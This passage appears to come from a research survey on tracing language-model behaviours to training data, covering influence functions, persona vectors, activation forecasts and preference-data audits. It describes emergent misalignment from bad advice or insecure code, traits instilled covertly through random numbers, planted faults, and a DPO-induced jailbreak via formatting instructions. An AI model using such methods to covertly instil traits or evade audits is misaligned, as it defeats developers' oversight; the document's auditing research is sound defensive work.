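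MAGIC was far more accurate than earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best alternatives. They also used LoRA to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B on a mixture of instruction datasets, and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average over training runs and the test fixed a single run. The methods were also tested on predicting loss, not how often a model shows a behaviour.

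For each φ, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. The judge-weighted gradient for a disposition is such a sum, so scoring every training example for sycophancy over 440 answers would take one pass. An auditor checking 20 dispositions would need 20 passes, which is equivalent to 60 to 100 fine-tuning runs and much less than retraining without each example in turn.

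Using fewer backward passes than queries loses a lot of accuracy. Chen and colleagues attributed 500 predictions with 50 backward passes, using combinations of queries chosen to give as much information as possible about the rest. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for a language model with 92 million parameters, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for one pass per query. Doubling the number of passes raised the scores to 0.45 and 0.55.

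MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. In long runs, the calculation can fail. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic problems. In a run of 30,518 steps, the sensitivities grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step back through training. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies them by about 10⁵³ over the run, more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping the growth made the scores finite but hardly useful, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

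The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints and attributed only the next 100 steps, which gave an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 for a model with 152 million parameters. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS close to zero on the same retraining results. On a smaller model, the method's LDS over 400 steps was −0.08, though the batches were also smaller, which may have contributed. These limits matter less for fine-tuning. One pass over 6,000 examples in batches of 32 takes under 200 steps, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of earlier training were enough to make a run smooth.

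Accuracy also depends on the learning rate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that approximate the same derivative with less compute. Most of these assume plain gradient descent, even for models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At 6 × 10⁻⁶ the correlation was only 0.28, even when AdamW was accounted for, because larger steps add more error to the linear approximation and the errors accumulate. MAGIC's 0.97 came from an easier test, predicting the effect of removing 1% of the data. Deng and colleagues predicted the much smaller effect of leaving one example out of one training step.

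### Different runs, different examples

MAGIC fixes the random seed, so it shows which examples shaped one particular model. An auditor needs this to explain a released model's behaviour, but a developer deciding whether to reuse a dataset wants to know how it would affect the next training run.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained model as a random draw. Training on *D* many times gives a distribution of values for φ, and removing an example changes that distribution. The example's influence can be measured as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or a distance between the whole distributions. In a small regression problem, removing the point that most affected the distribution moved the mean only modestly but made the results vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the mean.

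An example's effect can vary between training runs, which could matter for rare failures. If an example raises a behaviour rate by 20 percentage points in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others, the mean rises by only two points. A developer who looked only at the mean would miss that training could occasionally produce a bad model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions are the limit of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many low points. This gives the formula a meaning for neural networks that its original derivation did not.

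Influence estimates can differ greatly between training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The rankings predicted the results of retraining well within their own run but were almost useless for another.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo (November 2026), describes a similar problem at the level of tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then fine-tuned the original model again, leaving out of the loss the 27% of numbers that were most "anti-elephant". This model named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17% before fine-tuning,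 while leaving out a random 27% made little difference.

That is an impressive success for influence estimation, since nobody could have found those numbers by reading the data. But the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders with the same training recipe. The elephant rate also rose only to between 25 and 28% when Long and Paulo calculated the scores on the original model instead of one already trained on the numbers. In this case, at least, influence estimates were much more useful for explaining a behaviour than for predicting how to produce it.

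Averaging over runs can recover whatever the rankings have in common, which is nothing if the correlation between runs is zero. If the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.09, the top of Lee and colleagues' range, the average of 12 runs should correlate at about 0.74 with the true average influence, and the average of 50 runs at about 0.91. With MAGIC, 12 runs would take as much compute as 36 to 60 rounds of training.

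### Repetition and distractors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether attribution methods find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. For a fact stated in *N* documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top *N*.

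They then changed one property of the dataset at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions cut TRAK's recall to almost zero, however many documents stated each fact. The number of facts mattered less. BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names are distinctive. Keyword search would hardly help with emergent misalignment, where a test question about boredom shares few words with the insecure code in the training data.

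Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a training token the probability *p*, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss, and the right side contains the gradient of the negative log-odds. The factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient for tokens that the model has learned well, by a hundredfold at *p* = 0.99. After fine-tuning, the tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model predicts most confidently, so the usual score can give them less weight than the filler around them.

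They therefore switched the loss to negative log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.35 with the new loss, to 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, and to 1.00 with both. Retraining tests on a separate set of real facts supported the new loss. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8% when TRAK used its usual score and by 40% when it used negative log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

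Whether this helps with dispositions is an open question, since Yu and colleagues tested only questions with one-token answers. A security hole may take up only a few tokens of a long program, so averaging over the whole response could dilute it, but a flattering tone may be spread over every sentence, and keeping ten tokens would discard most of the evidence.

High-scoring examples may also be relevant without containing the property an auditor is looking for. *Under the Influence* tested this by training small language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern. On average, the examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern. The paper also cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

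### Pooling noisy scores

In their study of social reasoning and the pretraining data of OLMo3-7B, Matlin and colleagues judged influence scores for single documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted about 5.7 million documents into 576 bins by topic and format, such as literature or customer support, and averaged the scores within each bin. With 10,000 documents in a bin, averaging shrinks independent random errors a hundredfold, but it does not reduce errors that all the documents share, such as those from a poor choice of φ.

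The scores were checked by unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents, rather than by retraining. Forgetting the most influential documents in a topic hurt performance on a test of social reasoning more than forgetting random documents from the same topic. Evidence for this effect was weak on science and mathematics knowledge, and there was no effect on tests of social-science knowledge or science reasoning. Because this check compares documents within a topic, it tests the document scores more directly than the map of 576 bins. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

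Lee and colleagues also found that groups of data gave more stable results than single blocks. Two of the four formats in their arithmetic data, worked examples and simple sums, were two to three times as common among the most influential blocks as in the whole dataset. This pattern held across runs, although the rankings of single blocks did not. Both formats were overrepresented among the most harmful blocks as well as the most helpful, so their average influence was close to zero. Yet deleting all the worked examples left the model solving none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. The worked examples used the same format as the test, which may account for part of the drop. An auditor who pools scores should therefore look at their spread as well as their average.

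### Which errors more compute can cure

Even an exact derivative describes only small changes to the data. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. For the fine-tuned language model, it stayed above 0.99. An auditor can reduce this error by removing data in stages and recalculating the scores after each retraining run. In the example with four numbers, adding the separate estimates for removing the 10 and the 3 gives a mean of 2.75, but the true mean is 1.5. Removing the 10, refitting and then estimating the effect of removing the 3 gives 1.67.

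Interactions between examples are harder to deal with. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a removed group *S*:

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} u_i^{\top} H_\phi\, u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$$

Here *H*_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. If φ is a loss that curves upwards, two near-duplicates produce a large positive term, which reduces the predicted benefit of removing both below what the plain sum gives. The correction improved agreement with retraining on six combinations of model and dataset, where the largest model was a small image network. Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. This beat the earlier methods they compared on five of seven tasks, while choosing examples by their separate influence scores did worse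 than choosing at random.

However, the correction covers only the curvature of φ. In the example with four numbers, φ is the fitted value, which has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the prediction stays at 2.75. An earlier correction for how the weights respond to removing a group did worse on non-linear models.

| Source of error | Evidence of its size | Can more compute cure it? |
|---|---|---|
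| Curvature approximation | On Gemma-2B, EK-FAC did no better than guessing and MAGIC scored 0.97 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Largely, for short runs, at three to five times the cost of training per behaviour |
| Training randomness | Rankings from different runs had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09 (Lee and colleagues) | Partly; averaging many runs estimates the average effect but not the outcome of the next run |
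| Large removals | MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share removed rose from 1% to 5% (Chen and colleagues) | Largely, by removing data in stages and retraining after each |
| Interactions between examples | Selecting data by separate scores did worse than random selection (Heo and colleagues) | Only for groups the auditor chooses to test, since there are too many possible groups to retrain without each |

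## Can a model's activations predict what training will do?

To predict what training will do, an auditor can run the dataset through the starting model, record its activations, and compare them with a direction that corresponds to a trait. If the training responses lie further along that direction than the model's own answers do, training on them should move the model in that direction. This takes less work than estimating influence, which requires a gradient for every training example and, with most methods, a model that has already finished training.

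### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, showed how to find such a direction from little more than the name and description of a trait. A language model first writes pairs of opposed instructions, such as one telling an assistant to be evil and one telling it to be kind, and a list of questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model under study answers each question under both instructions, and an LLM judge discards the answers that failed to follow them. The persona vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the mean activations of the two remaining sets of answers, *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻:

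$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y \in Y^+} a_\ell(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Y^-|}\sum_{y \in Y^-} a_\ell(y)$$

Here *a*_ℓ(*y*) is the activation averaged over the tokens of answer *y*. Both sets answer the same questions, so most of the subject matter cancels and the trait remains. To check that the direction affects behaviour, one adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model generates text (steering). If the direction is right, the trait becomes stronger.

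A forecast also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning while training changes the weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since vectors taken from early in OLMo-3's pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

In *Persona Vectors*, the distance that fine-tuning moved a model along a vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the strength of the trait afterwards. That distance is only available after training. For a forecast, the same team used the projection difference. For *n* training examples, each with a prompt *xᵢ* and a response *yᵢ*, it is

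$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat v^{\top}\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]$$

where *y′ᵢ* is the starting model's own answer to the same prompt and *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length one.

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because a model learns little from text it would have written anyway. Suppose a training example asks for a film villain's speech, and the response scores 6 on the "evil" direction. If the starting model's own speech would score 5.8, the difference is only 0.2. A slightly callous reply to a question about loans might score 2, but if the model's usual reply scores −1, the difference is 3. By this measure the loan reply is the bigger risk, even though its raw score is lower.

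Runjin Chen's team also ranked real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection, by projection difference. Models trained on the highest-ranked conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. This held even after an LLM judge had removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait, so the ranking could be used to find conversations that instilled the trait but that the judge had missed.

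### Using the dataset itself as the vector

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a separate vector for each trait. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), runs the training examples through the starting model, takes the activation at the last token of each example, and averages these at every layer to get *h*_ℓ. It then adds a multiple of that average to the model's activations while the model answers test prompts:

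$$\tilde a_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha\, h_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_\ell(z_i)$$

The behaviour rate of this altered model is the forecast. No weights change.

The hardest test used datasets that instil a preference without mentioning it. People and language models had removed every example that seemed related to the target, yet training on the rest could still make a model name pandas as its favourite animal or Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader. Wang and colleagues found a trace of the target in the activations. When they converted each layer's activations into token probabilities, "New York City" was more probable for the New York dataset than for ordinary data, and the gap widened towards the end of each example.

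They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on ordinary instructions or on code. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

| Training data | Behaviour counted | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Names the panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York | Names New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Reagan | Names Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
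| UK | Names the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Instructions that discuss safety | Unsafe answers | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Instructions that do not | Unsafe answers | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | Unsafe answers | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | Unsafe answers | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 |

The forecasts for Panda and the UK are good. For Reagan, the direction is right, but the forecast of 22% is far too low, since the trained model names Reagan almost every time. For New York, the direction is wrong, because the rate fell after training. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the fall was probably a general effect of fine-tuning and not of the New York examples. MDF adds the average content of the data to the model but does not imitate the training process, so it would likely miss such an effect.

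The results for the ordinary control data are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues list a prediction of zero for all four preferences, which could mean either a rate of zero or no change. A rate of zero would be wrong for the three preferences that training left roughly unchanged, while no change would be wrong for New York, because training did shift that preference.

The simplest baseline for these forecasts is to predict that training will change nothing. For the four preferences, the average error is 46 percentage points for this baseline and 40.5 for MDF. For the four safety rates, it is 4.2 points for the baseline and 4.0 for MDF. MDF detected three preferences that a keyword search and GPT-4o both missed, so it is useful as a warning, but it adds very little as an estimate of how large the change will be.

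The choice of α further weakens the claim of prediction. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which seems to mean the highest forecast rather than the most accurate one. For the instructions that do not discuss safety, for instance, they reported the forecast of 52.1% at α = 2, although the forecast of 46.9% at α = 1 was closer to the actual 44.85%. An auditor could follow the same rule, because picking the highest forecast, unlike picking the most accurate, doesn't require knowing the outcome.

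But the highest rate over the range cannot fall below the starting rate, apart from sampling noise, because the model is unaltered at α = 0. Using the highest rate as the forecast therefore means that no dataset could have led to a forecast that New York would become less popular. A rise is also weak evidence when it is the largest of several results. A better test would choose α on one group of datasets and then forecast the effects of another.

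Any disturbance to the model may have caused some of the rise. For the instructions that discuss safety, subtracting the average (α = −2) raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. At α = 3, the output became repetitive nonsense. These problems may arise partly because *h*_ℓ contains everything the examples have in common, including features shared by almost any text, whereas the projection difference subtracts the model's own answers.

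MDF again underestimated a strong effect on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where it predicted 23.2% for Panda and training produced 63.4%. However, it is faster than training. The Panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took about seven and a half minutes on one GPU, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning, though at this scale a developer could also just train the model and measure it. Four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to predict a rise, but every example in that dataset carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and unbiased examples.

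### From influence functions to projections

Activation scores and influence functions look like unrelated tools, but Kowal and colleagues derived one from the other. The derivation starts from Concept Influence, with its query φ(θ) = *v*ᵀ*a*_θ(*x*) for a trait direction *v* and a test prompt *x*, and drops the Hessian. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that says how the activations for *x* change as the weights change, and let *g_z* be the gradient of the loss on training example *z* with respect to its activations. The chain rule gives

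$$I_v(z) \approx -\nabla\phi^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z) = -\,v^{\top} J(x)\,J(z)^{\top} g_z$$

The next step replaces *J*(*x*)*J*(*z*)ᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −*v*ᵀ*g_z*, where −*g_z* is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more probable. Kowal and colleagues approximate −*g_z* by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training response, which gives the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, *v*ᵀ*a*(*x_z*, *y_z*), which they call the vector filter.

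The strongest of these simplifications sets *J*(*x*)*J*(*z*)ᵀ, which describes how a training step on *z* carries over to the test prompt, to the identity. This assumes that the activations for the test prompt move exactly as those for the training example do, whatever the two texts are about. The assumption is plausible if both texts contain personal advice, but less so if the training example is a wrong answer to a school maths problem and the test prompt asks about revenge.

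Retraining experiments by Kowal and colleagues support this. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets, each half ordinary and half flawed. The flawed halves contained harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths solutions. They scored every example, then retrained the models either without the highest-scoring examples or on those alone. Selecting examples with Concept Influence changed the "evil" and sycophancy scores more reliably than selecting them with standard influence functions. Both methods used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. The projection methods also beat standard influence functions for "evil" on the opinion and medical-advice datasets. On the maths mistakes, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

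The vector filter ran about twenty times as fast as Concept Influence, and projection difference about eight times as fast, even without counting the time Concept Influence needs to estimate the curvature. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt. But the two faster methods do worst when a behaviour appears on topics far from the subject of the data, which is when an auditor most needs them.

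Using a direction instead of a text query changes which training examples rank highest, even though the underlying calculation is the same. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. Kowal and colleagues investigated the difference using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive on any given text and many of them interpretable. Their query was an answer that recommended buying a weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws in passing. Standard influence functions picked out training examples with features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out examples with features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

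A further test used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method tested, and the filter also needed the least compute. But the full English data had raised the "evil" score by less than two points, so the experiment is better evidence of how little data the model needed than of how well the filter finds harm.

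### Tracing a behaviour through preference data

Much post-training uses preference data, in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on this data, raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. An auditor can compare the two responses in each pair and does not need the model to write its own.

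Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire used this to trace a fault that nobody had planted. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

To build their probe, Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts that showed this pattern. For each prompt, they fed the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model and subtracted one set of activations from the other, then averaged the differences over the prompts. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they likewise subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe. The top-ranked pairs had crude or explicit requests, many with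 detailed instructions about tone and format, where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Retraining with the accepted and rejected labels swapped on those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and retraining without any pair that involved the four most problematic models cut the rate by 84%.

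The probe beat both an LLM judge and a version of LESS adapted to DPO when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. Xiao and Aranguri did not compare it with EK-FAC. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts, a search that began with 8,000 candidates. Each of the two models answered every candidate 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it, which made about 3.2 million answers to generate and judge. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it also needs this search, but the judge does not.

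Activation-based scores are more likely to work when a fault is conspicuous and the data contains clear examples of it. Rosser and Lee tested variants of Goodfire's scores on broad behaviours from supervised fine-tuning, and using them to choose which data to remove often worked less well than removing data at random.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviours without choosing one first. They computed difference vectors for random test prompts and random training pairs, compared every prompt with every pair, and grouped those with similar patterns. In one group of prompts, the model complied with harmful requests, and in others its formatting changed or its greetings became wordier. The harmful group mixed the fault they already knew about with more general compliance, and they do not claim they would have found the fault from the groups alone.

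### Forecasting from preference data

The probe needs answers from a model already trained with DPO, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues try to forecast what DPO will do from the data and the starting model in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its OLMo models.

They run all the responses through the model and use an SAE to record which features are active. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they group features that tend to occur together. For each pair *i* and feature group *m*, a score *u*_{i,m} records how much more the group appears in the accepted response than in the rejected one. They also sort the pairs into clusters with similar content, without regard to which response was accepted. The forecast for cluster *B_k* compares the average score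 inside the cluster with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar u_m(\text{inside } B_k) \;-\; \bar u_m(\text{outside } B_k)$$

If Δ is large and positive, the preferences in that cluster reward the concept more than those in the rest of the dataset. The comparison removes dataset-wide effects, such as accepted responses activating more features because they are longer. A second version of the analysis starts from clusters of similar prompts and identifies which concepts the accepted responses add there.

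Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's answers changed. The first analysis accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes (*R*² = 0.9), and the prompt-based analysis accounted for 58%. The prompt-based analysis is harder because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data.

An *R*² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from Dolci, and the same SAE features were used to make the forecast and to measure the outcome. DPO is supposed to make answers to such prompts resemble the accepted responses, so the result mainly shows that the features capture how the answers do so. It does not show that the method would forecast an effect on unrelated questions, such as the one caused by training on insecure code.

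The behaviours they found are better evidence. One part of Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often framed as fiction, and models did become less safe on standard tests after DPO. Another cluster rewarded flattering users who shared pseudo-profound ideas about physics. After DPO the model flattered such users more, but its scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work, describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. After DPO the model became more willing to write such stories, a change that presumably no one would have thought to test for.

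Finding the cause also suggests a remedy. Bhalla and colleagues could filter out the examples, add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour (so that the model attributes it to the prompt), steer the activations during training, or change the reward. The last option, reward shaping, replaces the reward *r* with

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s_u(x, y)$$

where *s_u* measures how strongly response *y* shows the unwanted concept *u*, and λ sets the size of the correction. The model then gains less from producing *u* merely because the accepted responses contain it. DPO has no separate reward, so they apply the correction to the ratio of probabilities that plays its role.

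These remedies were first tested on deliberately planted faults. When 5% of the training data was rewritten to mention goblins, the resulting model mentioned them in about half its answers, and all four remedies reduced this. On the real safety problem, reward shaping was the most consistent remedy across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests, generally without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the gain in ability from DPO.

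The narrower behaviours were harder to remove, even when they had been predicted correctly. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress the physics flattery, the fan fiction, a habit of inventing web links on sensitive topics, and knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. All four fell on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction persisted even after they filtered the matching examples out of the preference data. They found a much larger cluster of it in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, and suspect that other fiction in the preference data was enough to strengthen what the model had already learned.

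Concepts also overlap, so an attempt to reduce only bold text made emojis and tables rarer too. A direction that strengthened refusals in the starting model had less effect after the model was trained with that steering applied, perhaps because training had counteracted it. Any audit that reuses an old persona vector on a new model could have the same problem.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

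After training, a model's activations can reveal what the dataset was about, even to someone who has never seen it and even when the model is reading unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other and averaged the differences across samples for each of the first five tokens.

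Minder and colleagues found that the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning carried information about the training data. When they converted the difference into words, a model trained on false facts about baking gave "culinary", and one trained on number sequences that secretly instil a love of cats gave "cat" and "kitty". Adding the difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data. They then gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify, and the agent with the activation information earned a high grade for only 30% of the models.

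The likely reason is overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Removing the direction from the tuned models made them worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but it improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models tested.

A varied dataset gives the model no such shortcut. When Minder and colleagues mixed one part ordinary text with ten parts fine-tuning data, the trace shrank considerably. With equal parts, none of the agents could reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning data. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, but mostly the trace faded faster than the learning did. Broad chat training left little or no trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds that how readable such differences are depends on the training method, how the researchers generated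 the data and which earlier model they use for comparison. An auditor can therefore learn something from a clear trace but can't treat a missing one as evidence that the data was harmless.

### Access to weights and a trait to look for

All these methods need a model's internal activations. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's interface has its own data but not the activations, so only the provider could run the audit. Tracing a fault to its source requires more than activations. Ai2 (2026) points out that Goodfire's work relied on the published preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, and few developers release all of these.

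Most of the methods also need someone to name the trait. A persona vector starts from a description of the trait, and Concept Influence starts from a vector. MDF derives its vector from the data, but *Where do LLM values come from* notes that the auditor still has to know which behaviour to test for. For example, someone must think to ask the altered model about its favourite animal. The analysis of Dolci comes closest to an open-ended forecast, but it can only find concepts that the SAE represents and that differ between the accepted and rejected responses. It may find no such difference in a business-skills dataset that makes a model dishonest without containing a dishonest sentence.

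Ye and colleagues offer their 6,575 datasets as a testbed for this problem. They name persona vectors, MDF and the analysis of preference data as candidates for screening data before training, but their main results compare only human readers and language models. The preference-data analysis would need adapting, because their datasets contain single responses rather than preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues have built a version for unpaired data and used it to find the larger cluster of fan fiction.

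## Can attribution find the examples behind emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is a favourable test for attribution because researchers usually know which training examples are harmful. They can therefore compare a method's ranking with the true labels as well as retrain on filtered data. Recent tests still give conflicting results about which methods work. Some mainly measure how well a method separates harmful examples from harmless ones, while others mainly measure how well it separates the worst harmful examples from the mildest, and a method can do well on one task but poorly on the other.

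### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, taken from OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment. Each run used LoRA for one epoch on 5,900 examples from one of the three sets. A judge model then scored the answers to their 44 test questions from 0 to 9 for alignment, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned. After training on wrong career advice, about 45% of answers were misaligned.

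To check the influence scores, they removed a fifth of the career examples and trained twelve new models on the rest. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The least influential examples are also bad advice, and training on them alone still produces a misaligned model, but a less misaligned one. Presumably, including these milder examples keeps the rate below what the rest of the data would produce.

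Training on small subsets revealed much larger differences between the examples. A random 5% of the data (295 examples) gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than the full set, whereas 500 examples of insecure code had had little effect on GPT-4o. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues selected. When they repeated examples to match the number of training steps in the full run, the top 1% (59 examples) recovered most of the misalignment, and the bottom 1% added very little.

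Deletion is a weak test on a redundant dataset, because the 4,720 remaining examples are far more than the model needs. An auditor who saw the rate fall by only five points might wrongly conclude that the ranking was poor.

The scores also help predict misalignment for examples between the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately, misalignment mostly rose with predicted influence, from about 20 percentage points below the rate for a random tenth to about 20 points above it. Gradient cosine similarity predicted misalignment nearly as well as EK-FAC did, but an example's length and training loss had almost no predictive value.

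The scores partly measure how well an example teaches wrong career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave misaligned answers to career questions just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

The most influential answers are mostly absurd. One tells an architect that drawing more detailed blueprints is the main skill in data analysis, and another tells someone returning to work after a break to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. Many of the least influential answers are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. When a language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability, wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing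 training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence, so the gradients contain relevant information that the ratings don't.

This pattern does not fully agree with OpenAI's finding that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but that comparison used whole datasets and a different model. The mild examples here may also be closer to acceptable advice than to subtly harmful advice.

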